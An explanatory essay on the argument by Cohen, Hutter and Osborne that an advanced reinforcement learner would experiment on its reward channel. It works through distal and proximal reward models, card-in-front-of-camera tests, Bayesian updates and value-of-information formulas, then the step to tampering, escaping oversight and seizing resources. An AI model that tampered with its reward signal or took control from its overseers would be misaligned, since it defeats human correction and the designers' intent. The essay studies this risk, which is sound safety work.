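# Would a reward-maximizing agent experiment on its own reward channel?

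## The claim and the thought experiment behind it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns from experience which actions earn it a high score. This score, called the reward, is a number the agent receives at every step. A person might type it in, or a camera might read it off a display, and the agent's software treats whatever arrives as the reward. An agent that understood this arrangement well enough could be unsure whether its reward depends on the state of the world that the signal reports or on the signal itself.

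Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with the signal to resolve this doubt. The answer matters a great deal to a reward maximizer, and the agent would give up little by experimenting. Michael Cohen was then a doctoral student at Oxford working with Michael Osborne, and Marcus Hutter is known for a mathematical theory of ideal agents. They go on to conclude that the agent would take control of the world's resources and that humanity would not survive. The claim that the agent would experiment comes earlier in their argument and needs its own defense.

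### How a reinforcement learner works

At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward and an observation, which is whatever its sensors pick up. It uses its record of past actions, observations and rewards to predict what would follow from each available action, and it picks the one it expects to bring the most reward. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's public summary of the 2022 paper, compares the agent to a dog working out which actions lead to a treat.

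The designer chooses how far ahead the agent looks. An agent with a horizon of N steps tries to maximize the expected sum of its next N rewards, since it cannot be sure what will happen. With N = 1, it tries to maximize only the next reward. Cohen calls agents with short horizons myopic and exempts the most myopic from the argument. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation, and a good learning algorithm finds a policy with a high expected sum of rewards.

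The agent does not know at first how its actions affect its rewards. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter trace this problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson considered how a doctor with two untested treatments and a line of patients could cure as many of them as possible. A doctor who always gives the treatment that has done better so far may never discover that the other one is superior. If the doctor tries the other one and it turns out worse, some patients will miss out on a cure, but what the doctor learns helps all later patients.

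An agent that only maximizes reward can still have reason to experiment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how Hutter's idealized agent, AIXI, assigns probabilities to all the environments a computer could simulate and chooses actions with high expected reward across them, weighted by those probabilities. Because AIXI counts future rewards, it may explore to learn something that will increase its reward later, even if no one builds in curiosity.

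Some agents avoid most of this uncertainty. A chess or Go program has the rules from the start and only needs to find good moves. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen points out that no one can write down the rules of the real world in the same way. An agent acting there must therefore learn them for itself, including what its reward depends on.

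### The magic box

Cohen's thought experiment starts by assuming away the problem that usually dominates discussions of this kind, which is that designers often reward the wrong thing. In a familiar example, an agent in a boat-racing game collects points along the course and neglects the race. One might conclude from this that designers with a better measure of what they wanted would have had no trouble.

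Suppose the designers have a perfect measure. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always exactly how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The natural plan is to show the agent this number, let it learn how its actions change the number, and have it choose the actions that raise it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes ordinary reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed but captures the designers' intention poorly, from wireheading, in which the agent manipulates the measurement. (The word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers stimulated themselves compulsively and ignored food.) The magic box is a perfect measure by assumption, which rules out ordinary reward hacking but not wireheading.

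A number on a box has no effect on a program in a computer across the room, so someone has to point a camera at the box, run software that recognizes the digits, and send the result down a wire to the agent. This physical route is the agent's reward channel. Replacing the box with economic statistics from a financial terminal would not remove the channel, since the statistics would also have to reach the agent through some equipment.

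The interviewers on Hear This Idea asked why we couldn't just tell the agent in words to make the world better. Cohen replied that a program for choosing actions has to do something definite with its inputs, and that there is no clear way to turn a sentence into a rule for choosing actions that does what the sentence means. He described this as unsolved rather than impossible. Chatbots do follow written instructions, but their developers trained them to do so, first on human text and then with rewards for good answers, which also came through a channel.

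### Two models that fit the same past

After running for a while with the camera facing the box, the agent tries to infer from its history what its rewards have depended on. At least two hypotheses fit. Under the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while under the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. "Distal" means far from the agent and "proximal" means near it. Cohen borrows the terms from the problem of distal content in the philosophy of mind. A cow in a field causes a thought about a cow, but so does the pattern of light from the cow that reaches the eye, and a theory of meaning has to explain why the thought is about the cow and not the light.

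The distal model is *r* = *b* and the proximal model is *r* = *c*, where *r* is the reward at some step, *b* is the number on the box and *c* is the number the camera sees. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, *b* and *c* have been equal at every step, so the two models predict the same rewards for everything the agent has experienced. More experience of the same sort doesn't help the agent tell them apart, so any preference it has between them comes from its prior, meaning the probabilities it held before seeing any evidence. If it began by thinking the distal model nine times as likely as the proximal one, it should still think so after a million ordinary readings.

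When one of the interviewers asked which model is true, Cohen answered that the two are equally correct if the agent never interrupts the channel. Their predictions differ only for cases that have not happened yet, such as someone holding a card with a different number on it in front of the camera.

The proximal model stands for a family of hypotheses. Reward might equal the number sent down the wire, or the value in a particular memory cell of the computer. The same ambiguity arises without a magic box. In Oxford's version, the designers want people to be happy and reward the agent when its camera detects a smile, so the agent has to consider both the smiling person and the state of the camera's sensor as possible explanations for its reward. Similarly, if a person types in how satisfied they are, either their satisfaction or what they type could explain the reward.

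The idea that a reward-seeking agent might corrupt its own input is older than the 2022 paper. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard describes an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that an agent can use to alter what it observes. Their reward-seeking agent gets a constant reward of 1 with the device and less than 1 on average without it. The agent is unsure only whether the device exists, and exploring can bring it close to certainty. Ring and Orseau take it as settled that the device, if it exists, would increase the agent's reward, whereas Cohen's agent is unsure whether tampering would do so. If reward really depended on the box in Cohen's thought experiment, covering the camera would gain the agent nothing, and an agent convinced of this distal model would try to improve the world, as its designers hoped. The agent has something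 to test because both models are viable, which Cohen thinks earlier arguments about AI risk missed.

### The six assumptions

Cohen and his co-authors do not claim that every reinforcement learner would run the experiment or threaten anyone. Their conclusions rest on six assumptions, which Cohen sets out in this order in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
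2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
3. The agent does not start out with an overwhelming prior in favor of the distal model.
4. Experiments that would tell the two models apart are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would let it seize control of the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

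The second and fourth assumptions, that the agent plans rationally and that experiments require few resources, imply that the agent will run the experiment. The first and third ensure that there is an open question for the experiment to answer.

Cohen argues for the first with an example in which an agent plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must spend its first few attempts at each game finding out what earns points and the rest earning them. An agent that could not form and test ideas about the source of its reward would fail at this, and Cohen holds that many economically valuable tasks are similar. If people can think of both the distal and the proximal model, a very advanced agent should think of them too.

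Some researchers reject the starting point. In the post "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a trained system without necessarily becoming something the system pursues, much as a breeder can select dogs for a trick without any dog caring about the selection. Cohen answers that an agent placed in new games has to treat the score it sees as evidence about what to aim for, and that an agent is unlikely to collect reward far better than any human without trying to. This seems convincing for agents that must discover their task as they go, but much less so for a system that does one familiar job. Cohen concedes that such a system may never reason about reward explicitly.

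Cohen gives chess as an exception to the third assumption. "I get reward when I win" is a very simple hypothesis. The alternative has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a physical process that a player could somehow disturb by moving pieces. An agent that knows only chess would find this alternative so unlikely that testing it would waste moves. But an agent whose work requires it to understand cameras and computers already has most of the proximal model, and the rest adds little complexity. The assumption does not require the two models to be equally likely. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen wrote that the agent could find the intended reading of reward quite a bit more plausible and still think wireheading worth trying "just in case", given a long horizon and a test that required little sacrifice.

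Cohen illustrates rational planning with two extreme cases. An agent that thinks one model is a billion times likelier than the other, and cares only about its next five rewards, should not run a test. An agent that finds both models plausible and has a long future ahead should run one if it can do so without giving up much. Between these extremes, the decision depends on the value of information, which is the extra reward the agent expects from learning the answer before it chooses. Speaking to the Center for AI Policy in 2024, Cohen summarized the assumption by saying that the agent gathers information when its value exceeds what the agent must give up to get it. He thinks ordinary progress in the field would produce agents like this, but he does not treat this as inevitable, because he has designed a pessimistic agent that violates the assumption.

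In the podcast interview, Cohen gives the least support for the assumption that the agent can find experiments that sacrifice little reward, saying only that a brilliant agent can usually come up with one. This sounds right for placing a card in front of a camera, but it is less clear that it holds once the people around the agent start reacting to the card.

### A test is not tampering

The article in The Conversation makes a claim that is modest by the standards of this literature, that a sufficiently advanced and rational agent "should test both possibilities, if that can be done without risking much reward." A test here is a brief interference with the reward channel to learn which model is true, while tampering is a lasting interference to collect more reward. Putting a card in front of the camera could be either, depending on how long the card stays there and what the agent wants from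 it.

In the argument, the agent tampers only after its test has favored the proximal model. From then on it aims to keep the camera looking at a 1 for as long as possible. Keeping it there that long threatens people because asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could all damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk a little further, so the agent would compete with humanity for all usable energy. This step needs the last two assumptions, that seizing control is possible and that the agent would win the contest. A reader could accept that the agent would experiment but reject the takeover, for instance because the agent has no means of carrying it out.

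Short summaries tend not to distinguish the two. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), a later paper by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, restates the conclusion in one sentence: under certain assumptions, capable reinforcement learners would probably see an incentive to escape oversight, intervene in the process that sets their reward and use force to keep control of it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the 2022 paper as a limiting-case analysis of an agent that intervenes in its own reward. Neither summary mentions an experiment. But an agent that still takes the distal model seriously needs a reason to intervene in the channel for the first time, and in Cohen's account that reason is the value of what it would learn.

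Instead of testing, the agent could do the intended task and leave the reward channel alone. One argument for this policy is that the agent gives up some reward while it experiments, and its operators may switch it off when they notice. A cautious agent might also avoid the test because of a small chance of permanent loss, even when the average outcome looks good. Or the test may be unnecessary, because the agent can learn the answer some other way or would act the same whatever the answer was.

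## How the test tells the hypotheses apart

In the simplest version of the test, the agent puts a card between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the card has 0.9 written on it. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The camera films the card, the software recognizes the digits, and the agent receives 0.9 down the wire as its next reward.

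Before the test, the agent's past rewards had always matched the box. Cohen and Hutter point out in The Conversation that this is no longer true after the test, but the rewards still match everything the camera has seen. The agent therefore drops the distal model and starts choosing actions for their effect on the camera.

Anyone who built the equipment could have predicted this result because, as Cohen told Hear This Idea, the agent's algorithm would treat the number on the paper like any other reward. But the agent does not know this at the start. In a forum comment, Cohen describes it as wondering whether the supervisor's wishes or the physical signal "constitutes" reward.

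The test takes other forms in other channels. In the University of Oxford's example of rewarding smiles, the agent glues a printed photograph of a smiling person onto the camera's sensor. If reward depends on real people smiling, the photograph should earn nothing while everyone nearby is frowning. Cohen's example of a chatbot that works to hear "perfect, that's great" has the same weak point. The praise has to reach the chatbot through something like a microphone, so a recording could supply it.

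### Why watching is not enough

Cohen discusses a video game in which the player has to reach a star that is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. A player who does well may have learned either to reach the star or to go right, and no amount of practice on the same levels will show which of the two earns the points. If a new level puts the star on the left, the player can try one direction and see whether the points arrive. The agent with the magic box never gets a case like this while its equipment works properly, because the camera shows it the same number as the box, so it has to use the card to create one.

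An observation favors one hypothesis over another only if the first made it more probable, and the two models give every ordinary reading the same probability. Normally the number on the box determines the number the camera sees. The card breaks this connection by letting the agent change what the camera sees without changing the box. If the reward then changes with the card, the agent can't attribute the change to the box, which still shows 0.6. The card must show a different number, because with a card showing 0.6 the connection would still be broken but both models would predict the same reward.

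An accident can separate the models just as well as a deliberate intervention. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay that followed the 2022 paper, Cohen imagines a program learning from statements that people have labeled as true. The label might track whether the statement is true, whether a person would judge it true, or whether someone presses the right button. If the labeler misjudges a single statement, that refutes the first hypothesis, and if their finger slips, that refutes the second as well. Cohen also concedes that the 2022 argument needed an extra assumption, that the agent can arrange a test. An agent that has permanently stopped seeing its rewards cannot arrange one, because the distal and proximal models will never again predict different observations.

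### The update in numbers

Because the models so far have been exact, a single mismatch refutes one for good. A more realistic agent would allow for errors, since the card might slip or the software might misread a digit. The following invented numbers illustrate how such an agent would update.

Suppose the agent's prior is 0.6 for the distal model and 0.4 for the proximal model. In any test, the reward matches the true model's prediction 95% of the time and the false model's prediction 5% of the time. The agent runs the test and receives the card's number. Bayes' rule tells it to multiply each prior by the probability of this result under that model, then rescale so that the two add up to 1:

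P(proximal, given the card's number) = (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.38 / 0.41 ≈ 0.93

A second test with the same result raises this posterior to about 0.996. If the reward had matched the box in the first test, the probability of the distal model would have risen from 0.6 to about 0.97.

Each time the agent receives the card's number, the odds in favor of the proximal model are multiplied by 0.95/0.05, or 19. They start at 2 to 3 and rise to about 13 to 1 after the first time and 241 to 1 after the second. An ordinary reading with no card leaves the odds unchanged.

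This factor doesn't depend on the prior, so a few tests can overturn a strong opinion. An agent that began by thinking the distal model nine times as likely would give the proximal model a probability of 0.68 after one such result and 0.98 after two. Even an agent that started at a billion to one would come to favor the proximal model after eight in a row, although it might never think the first test worth running. This assumes that errors in different tests are independent. If one fault could produce the card's number every time, repeating the test would add much less.

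### What the card leaves open

The card changes what the camera sees, what the wire carries and what the memory cell holds together, so it is evidence against the hypothesis that reward depends on the number the box shows, but it doesn't favor any one of the other three. To distinguish the camera hypothesis from the wire hypothesis, the agent has to interfere between the camera and the wire, and to distinguish the wire hypothesis from the memory cell hypothesis, it has to interfere further along. The table shows what each model predicts when the box shows 0.6 and the agent introduces 0.9 at different points.

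| Where the agent introduces 0.9 | Reward equals the box | Reward equals the camera | Reward equals the wire | Reward equals the memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| On a card in front of the camera | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| On the wire | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| In the memory cell | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the agent's program reads its reward from the memory cell, the agent receives 0.9 in each of the last three rows. Each row rules out one more model than the row above it, so an agent willing to start with the memory cell could rule out the other three models at once.

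The agent may be able to decide what to do without knowing which of the three proximal models is correct. Keeping a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera also puts a 1 on the wire and in the memory cell, so all three models predict full reward for as long as the equipment works.

A distal model can also fit the test results if it includes an exception for the card. Such a model could say that reward equals the number on the box unless a card is in the way, in which case it equals the number on the card. This fits every ordinary reading too. Suppose that in the illustration above, 0.05 of the 0.6 originally given to the distal model belonged to this patched version. After two tests, the patched version would have a probability of about 0.11 and the proximal model about 0.89. More cards would hardly change these probabilities, because the two models predict the same reward every time.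 The earlier figure of 0.996 depended on having only two models to choose from.

The patched model's survival doesn't help the designers much, because that model also predicts that a card with a 1 on it will bring a reward of 1. An agent that believed it would have the same reason to leave the card up. The exception would protect the designers only if it made rewards from cards worthless to the agent, but an agent built to maximize the number it receives has no other measure by which to value some of those numbers less. A narrower exception, covering only the card the agent used, would keep the agent working on the box for now. But it would fail at the next card and another exception would be needed, and an agent that prefers simple hypotheses would give the model less weight with each added exception.

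### Why the test can't favor the designers

Cohen and colleagues state in their abstract that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent." The message is the reward, and the referent is what the designers meant to report by sending it. If the designers send a large reward because the world is going well, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that."

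This is consistent with a test that can raise the proximal model above 0.99, because a test can refute the distal model but can never refute the idea that the sending is what matters. Something sent every large reward the agent receives, so this idea fits any history the agent could have. If the designers notice the card and tell the agent that this was not what they meant, their correction also reaches the agent as a message, and the agent can suppose that sending the right messages was always the goal. The distal model fails as soon as the box and the reward disagree. In the illustration, the agent could have received the box's number during a test, but only by mistake if the channel works as described.

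An agent might instead care about what its designers meant and treat the reward only as evidence of it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that try to maximize a true reward, which may differ from the reward they observe. In one example, a house robot gets maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell whether showering is really that good or the reading is wrong, and it has the same problem with any reward it gets for baking cakes. The paper proves that if every pattern of corruption is possible, no policy does well in the worst case. Any policy's worst-case regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth from the start, is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Receiving 0.9 from a card would not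 show an agent like this what the designers wanted.

According to Everitt and colleagues, the difficulty arises because an ordinary reinforcement learner finds out the reward of a situation only by being in it, so nothing ever contradicts an inflated reading. They propose giving the agent more than one source of information about each situation's reward. Suppose there are two situations, each worth 0 or 1. Each provides a report on the value of both, and the agent knows that at most one of them gives false reports. If both reports give 0 for the first situation and 1 for the second, the agent can trust them, because any other values would mean that both reports were wrong. If each situation reports only on itself, the same readings leave three of the four possible combinations open, because either report could be false. The shower robot could get a second source by going to the kitchen and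 asking someone whether showering is any good.

This seems like progress, but it depends on a limit to how many sources can be wrong. The authors acknowledge that without one, the agent can't distinguish honest reports from reports that are all false in a consistent way. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen raises a similar objection to richer feedback in general. Whatever kind of information the designers provide about the goal, one of the agent's hypotheses will be that the goal is to control the equipment that delivers that information.

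### Staging the card trick in training

An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested that the designers could run the experiment first. During training, they would put a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times and tell the agent that the resulting rewards were not real.

Cohen's answer depended on how the operators would tell the agent that a reward was wrong. Suppose they have a button that marks the current reward as wrong and sends a signal to the agent's computer. The distal model doesn't change, but in the proximal model, reward now equals the number the camera sees only while nobody is pressing the button. While somebody is pressing it, the proximal model can predict any number, because the agent sees no valid reward to compare with the prediction. Both models therefore fit every staged trick. They still make different predictions about what happens if a card appears in front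 of the camera while nobody is pressing the button, and the agent could test that case itself.

The training might still help, since the extra clause makes the proximal model more complicated. Cohen allowed that designers might be able to add complications until the agent stopped considering the model at all, which would break the assumption that the agent has no overwhelming prior in favor of the distal model. He didn't know whether this was reasonable and said he would like others to look into it. In our invented example, if each added clause halved the odds of the proximal model, ten clauses would lower its probability from 0.4 to less than 0.001. Three card tests with nobody at the button would then raise it to about 0.82. So such complications could work only if they led the agent to conclude that the tests were not worth running.

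### Agents that learn goals from human actions

Some agents don't receive rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes what a person does, infers a goal that would explain it, and pursues that goal. The problem can still arise, because the person's actions have to reach the agent somehow, for instance as recordings on a machine.

In an assistance game, a machine tries to help a person whose goal it must work out from their behavior. Cohen finds the same two models here. Under the distal model, the person chose their actions because of their good effects in the world. Under the proximal model, the person wanted another reliable effect of those actions, that human-like actions end up on the agent's machine. An agent that believed the proximal model would take over the machine to make sure that such actions kept appearing there. The abstract by Cohen and colleagues in the British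 Library's catalogue mentions "an analogous failure mode" in approximate solutions to assistance games.

Cohen says an agent of this kind has a similar incentive to test the two models, although the test would look slightly different. He adds that the agent may be somewhat more likely to find the proximal model implausible from the start. That seems right, since few people do anything just to fill up a recording.

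It is also less obvious how the test would go, because the agent has no reward to check its predictions against. The agent might add some human-like actions to the record and see how the person reacts. If the person deletes them, the deletion is also a human action, and it is hard to explain if the person only wanted a full record. This experiment could therefore count against the proximal model, which the card never does when the channel works. But the agent can't see unrecorded actions, so it can't directly check whether people behave the same when their actions aren't recorded.

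In some cases no experiment would help, because both hypotheses predict the same observations whatever the agent does. Everitt and colleagues describe a world with two states, in which the agent tries to learn which state a person prefers. When the agent lets the person act in the second state, it always sees them choose the action that favors staying there, yet half the time they end up in the first state. The person may prefer the second state but be able to stay only half the time. Or they may prefer the first state and be trying to leave, succeeding half the time, while the agent misperceives their actions. If the agent considers misperception less likely, it will settle in the second state for good, which is the worst possible outcome if the person prefers the first. The person's choices in the first state can't correct the mistake, because those choices don't affect what happens next.

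## When an answer is worth paying for

Putting a card in front of the camera can show the agent which model is true, but it takes time the agent could have spent earning reward. Whether the test is worth running depends on the value of information. A general result from decision theory about this quantity, combined with a few more assumptions, gives a formula for the test's value.

### Free information

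An agent's utility is whatever it tries to maximize, which for a reinforcement learner is total reward. Suppose an agent can make an observation before it chooses an action, and observing does not itself reduce its utility. If the agent maximizes expected utility, it never expects to do worse by observing first, and it expects to do better if there is some chance that the result will change its choice. Pettigrew (2024) calls this the Value of Information Theorem in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, call it Good's Theorem and paraphrase it as "look before you leap if looking is free."

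The proof is short. Let *e* stand for a possible result of the observation, P(*e*) for its probability, and U(*a*, *e*) for the expected utility of action *a* given that result. An agent that chooses now has to pick one action for all results, so it picks the action with the best average:

V(choose now) = max over *a* of [ Σ P(*e*) · U(*a*, *e*) ]

An agent that looks first can pick the best action for each result:

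V(look first) = Σ P(*e*) · [ max over *a* of U(*a*, *e*) ]

Both formulas use the same numbers and differ only in whether the agent averages before or after it maximizes. The agent that chooses now takes the action with the highest average value, *a**. The agent that looks first can still choose *a** whatever it sees, so for every result its best option is worth at least U(*a**, *e*). The average of these maxima is therefore at least as large as the average for *a**, which is V(choose now). It is strictly larger if some result with a positive probability would make another action better than *a**.

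Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government choosing a tax system to maximize the nation's total income. If the government can pick the best system for each state separately, the total will be at least as high as under any single national system, because the government could always give every state the same system.

The guarantee covers only the utility the agent expects before it learns the answer, since true information can still mislead. In Pettigrew's example, you think sunny, windy and rainy weather are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to you, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. You would stay in, because going out is worth only 7 on average. If you then learn that it isn't raining, going out is worth 10 on average, so you go. But if it is windy, you get 6 instead of the 8 you would have had by staying in. Finding out whether it is raining is still a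 good idea, because it raises your expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

### Who proved it

The theorem answers a question that bothered philosophers for decades: if a probability is correct relative to what you know, why should you prefer one based on more knowledge? John Maynard Keynes raised the problem in 1921 and found it "highly perplexing." *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey worked out an answer in a two-page note but did not publish it before his death in January 1930. The philosopher Brian Skyrms found the note in Ramsey's papers in 1986.

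The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published the first version in 1931, after spending a year at Cambridge. She compared two people making the same series of bets, one of whom knows more about each case. Torsell illustrates her argument with a bag of colored coins. The coins land heads half the time on average, but red ones land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%. If the bag contains only these two colors, 40% of the coins must be red. Someone who can't see the colors will guess half the tosses correctly, while someone who can will guess heads for red and tails for blue and be right 74% of the time.

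Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954 as part of his theory of rational choice. Philosophers usually cite the version in I. J. Good's three-page note from 1967. Good's argument covers any choice among a set of actions and needs only the agent's own probabilities, whereas Hosiasson's covered a particular series of bets and made some assumptions about how often events really occur.

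### What the theorem assumes

The agent must maximize expected utility. Some other decision rules, including ones that give extra weight to bad outcomes, can lead an agent to refuse free information.

The agent must also update by conditionalization, which means adopting the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the result it saw. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the agent must be certain in advance that it will do this and then choose the best action. He imagines a prisoner who has good reason not to run an experiment, because they expect a worm in their brain to make them believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows.

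The observation must not use up money or time, or mean missing other opportunities. It also must not affect anything the choice depends on. For example, striking a match to check that it is dry uses up the match.

Pettigrew adds that what the agent learns must be true and that the possible results must not overlap. Ahmed and Salow illustrate the problem with overlapping results using an unmarked clock that has one hand and sixty possible positions. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 52, they learn that it is at 51, 52 or 53, which makes an odd number look twice as likely as an even one. They would then pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the number is odd, and they would lose. If the hand is at an odd position, they would make the opposite mistake. Anyone who knows this in advance should decline to look, even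 if looking is free.

The card test avoids the clock's problem, because the agent receives either the box's number or the card's number and can tell which. Cohen assumes that the agent plans rationally, which includes maximizing expected utility and updating its beliefs sensibly. Running the test has a downside, but if that downside is a fixed loss of reward, the agent can subtract the loss from the value of the information. The calculation below also assumes that the test leaves everything else unchanged, which is harder to settle.

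### The gain from testing

Let *p* be the probability that the agent gives the proximal model. The ordinary policy earns *h* per step under either model, since the box and the camera agree as long as the agent leaves the channel alone. Tampering earns 1 per step if the proximal model is true and *l* if the distal model is true. Assume that *l* is less than *h*, because an agent occupied with the camera is not improving whatever the box measures. The agent has *N* steps left, and the test costs *c* in lost reward. (From here on, *c* is this cost and not the number the camera sees.)

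If the test always gives the right answer, the agent will tamper when the proximal model is true and follow the ordinary policy when it is false.

| Plan | Reward per step if proximal | Reward per step if distal | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | *h* | *h* | *h* |
| Tampering | 1 | *l* | *p* + (1 − *p*)*l* |
| Test, then choose | 1 | *h* | *p* + (1 − *p*)*h* |

The gain from testing is the difference between the last row and the better of the two rows above it, multiplied by *N*, minus the cost. Where the ordinary policy is the better uninformed choice, this comes to

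*N*·[*p* + (1 − *p*)*h* − *h*] − *c* = *N*·*p*·(1 − *h*) − *c*

Where tampering is the better uninformed choice, it comes to

*N*·[*p* + (1 − *p*)*h* − *p* − (1 − *p*)*l*] − *c* = *N*·(1 − *p*)·(*h* − *l*) − *c*

Each formula multiplies the chance that the test will change the agent's choice by the reward it gains from the change. In the first, the agent would have done the intended task without the test, and with probability *p* it discovers that tampering yields 1 − *h* more reward per step. In the second, it would have tampered, and with probability 1 − *p* it discovers that tampering yields *h* − *l* less reward per step than the intended task.

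*Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013) presents a learning algorithm based on two cases in which new knowledge can raise an agent's future reward. The agent may learn that an action it had ranked lower is actually the best, or that its favorite is worse than the runner-up. Otherwise, it carries on as before and the knowledge is worth nothing. The algorithm compares the possible gain from new knowledge with the reward the agent expects to lose by trying an action other than its favorite.

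If *h* = 0.8 and *l* = 0, the ordinary policy earns 0.8 per step, and tampering earns nothing if the distal model is true. At *p* = 0.5, tampering earns 0.5 on average and testing first earns 0.9, so the test gains 0.1 per step over the ordinary policy, before subtracting the reward lost by running it. At *p* = 0.9, an agent that didn't test would tamper and earn 0.9 on average, while testing first would earn 0.98, a gain of 0.08.

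The gain is largest at *p* = 0.8, where it reaches 0.16 per step and the ordinary policy and tampering look equally good. In general, this point is *p* = (*h* − *l*)/(1 − *l*). The graph Skyrms uses to explain the value of information also works here. As *p* goes from 0 to 1, the informed agent's expected reward rises in a straight line from 0.8 to 1. The uninformed agent's expected reward stays at 0.8 until *p* reaches 0.8, then climbs to 1. The gain is the gap between the two lines, which is widest at the bend. It is smaller at *p* = 0.5 because the agent there is surer what to do, even though it is less sure which model is true.

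The gain from testing also depends on how much the agent already earns from the intended task. If the ordinary policy earned 0.99 per step, then at *p* = 0.5 the test would gain only 0.005 per step, because tampering could hardly improve on that policy. Designers could therefore weaken the agent's reason to test, but not remove it, by setting a task on which it can score near the maximum.

### Tests that can be wrong

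The formulas assume a conclusive test. In the earlier illustration, the reward matches the true model's prediction 95% of the time. With that test, the gain at *p* = 0.5 falls from 0.1 to 0.075 per step, because the agent will sometimes tamper when it shouldn't and sometimes fail to tamper when it should.

A test's fallibility reduces its value more when the agent starts out fairly confident. If the agent thinks the distal model is nine times as likely as the alternative, *p* = 0.1, and receiving the card's number once raises *p* only to 0.68. This is still below the 0.8 needed to change its policy, so the agent would keep the ordinary policy whatever the result, and a single test would have no value.

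The agent may still have reason to start testing. If it plans to repeat the test whenever the first result favors the proximal model, a second such result would raise *p* to 0.98 and make tampering the better choice. This plan gains about 0.016 per step, compared with 0.02 for a perfect test, and requires 1.14 tests on average. If the agent gives up one unit of reward for each test, it recovers the loss after about 70 steps. An agent that judged each test in isolation would never start, because it would ignore what the first result lets it do next. Dearden and colleagues avoid calculating such plans by valuing an action as if it would reveal the truth outright, which gives an upper limit on the value of a single trial.

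### Odds and horizons

The agent gives up reward once to run the test but may benefit from the result at every later step. When the ordinary policy is the better choice without a test result, the test is worth running if *N* is greater than *c*/[*p*(1 − *h*)]. With *h* = 0.8 and *c* = 1, the most reward the agent could earn in a step, an agent with *p* = 0.5 needs a horizon of more than 10 steps. The table shows how much reward a perfect test gains before *c* is subtracted.

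| Probability of the proximal model | 5 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.000000001 | 0.0000002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 160 | 160,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 8 | 8,000 |

These figures fit the two extreme cases that Cohen gave on Hear This Idea. With billion-to-one odds and five rewards left, an agent that favors the distal model gains about a billionth of a unit of reward from the test, and one that favors the proximal model gains about four billionths. Giving up almost any reward to run the test would outweigh either gain. An agent with even odds and a million steps left would gain 100,000 units, so the test would be worthwhile even if it meant giving up a lot of reward.

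Cohen's contrast changes the odds and the horizon together, but either alone can determine whether the test is worth running. With five steps left and even odds, the test is worth running only if it gives up less than half a unit of reward. Even at a billion to one against the proximal model, a test that gives up one unit is worthwhile if the agent has more than about five billion steps left. That many steps would take almost 160 years for an agent that acts once a second, and about two months for one that acts a thousand times a second.

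This quantifies the suggestion that designers could make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to take seriously. In the earlier illustration, ten added clauses lowered the model's probability from 0.4 to about 0.00065. With *h* = 0.8 and a perfect test that uses up one unit of reward, that lower probability would deter an agent with a horizon shorter than about 7,700 steps. Each further clause would double that horizon limit. Shortening the horizon looks like the more dependable way to discourage testing, since designers set the horizon but can only guess at an advanced agent's prior.

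Many agents have no fixed horizon and instead discount the future, multiplying each later reward by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. A factor of 0.99 has roughly the same effect on the gain as a horizon of 100 steps. Such an agent might run forever and still have no reason to test a billion-to-one possibility.

The same arithmetic suggests that an agent that is going to test should do so early. At even odds, it loses an expected 0.1 units of reward for each step it waits, provided that waiting doesn't reduce the reward the test uses up or make the test more reliable.

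### Wanting reward and wanting knowledge

A reward maximizer such as AIXI explores only to get more reward later, so it has no reason to seek information that won't improve its choices. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with adding a bonus for novel observations. Without such a bonus, AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough.

Such an agent would leave many questions about its reward channel unanswered. For instance, it would not give up any reward to learn whether its reward depends on the camera, the wire or the memory cell if it would keep the card up whatever the answer.

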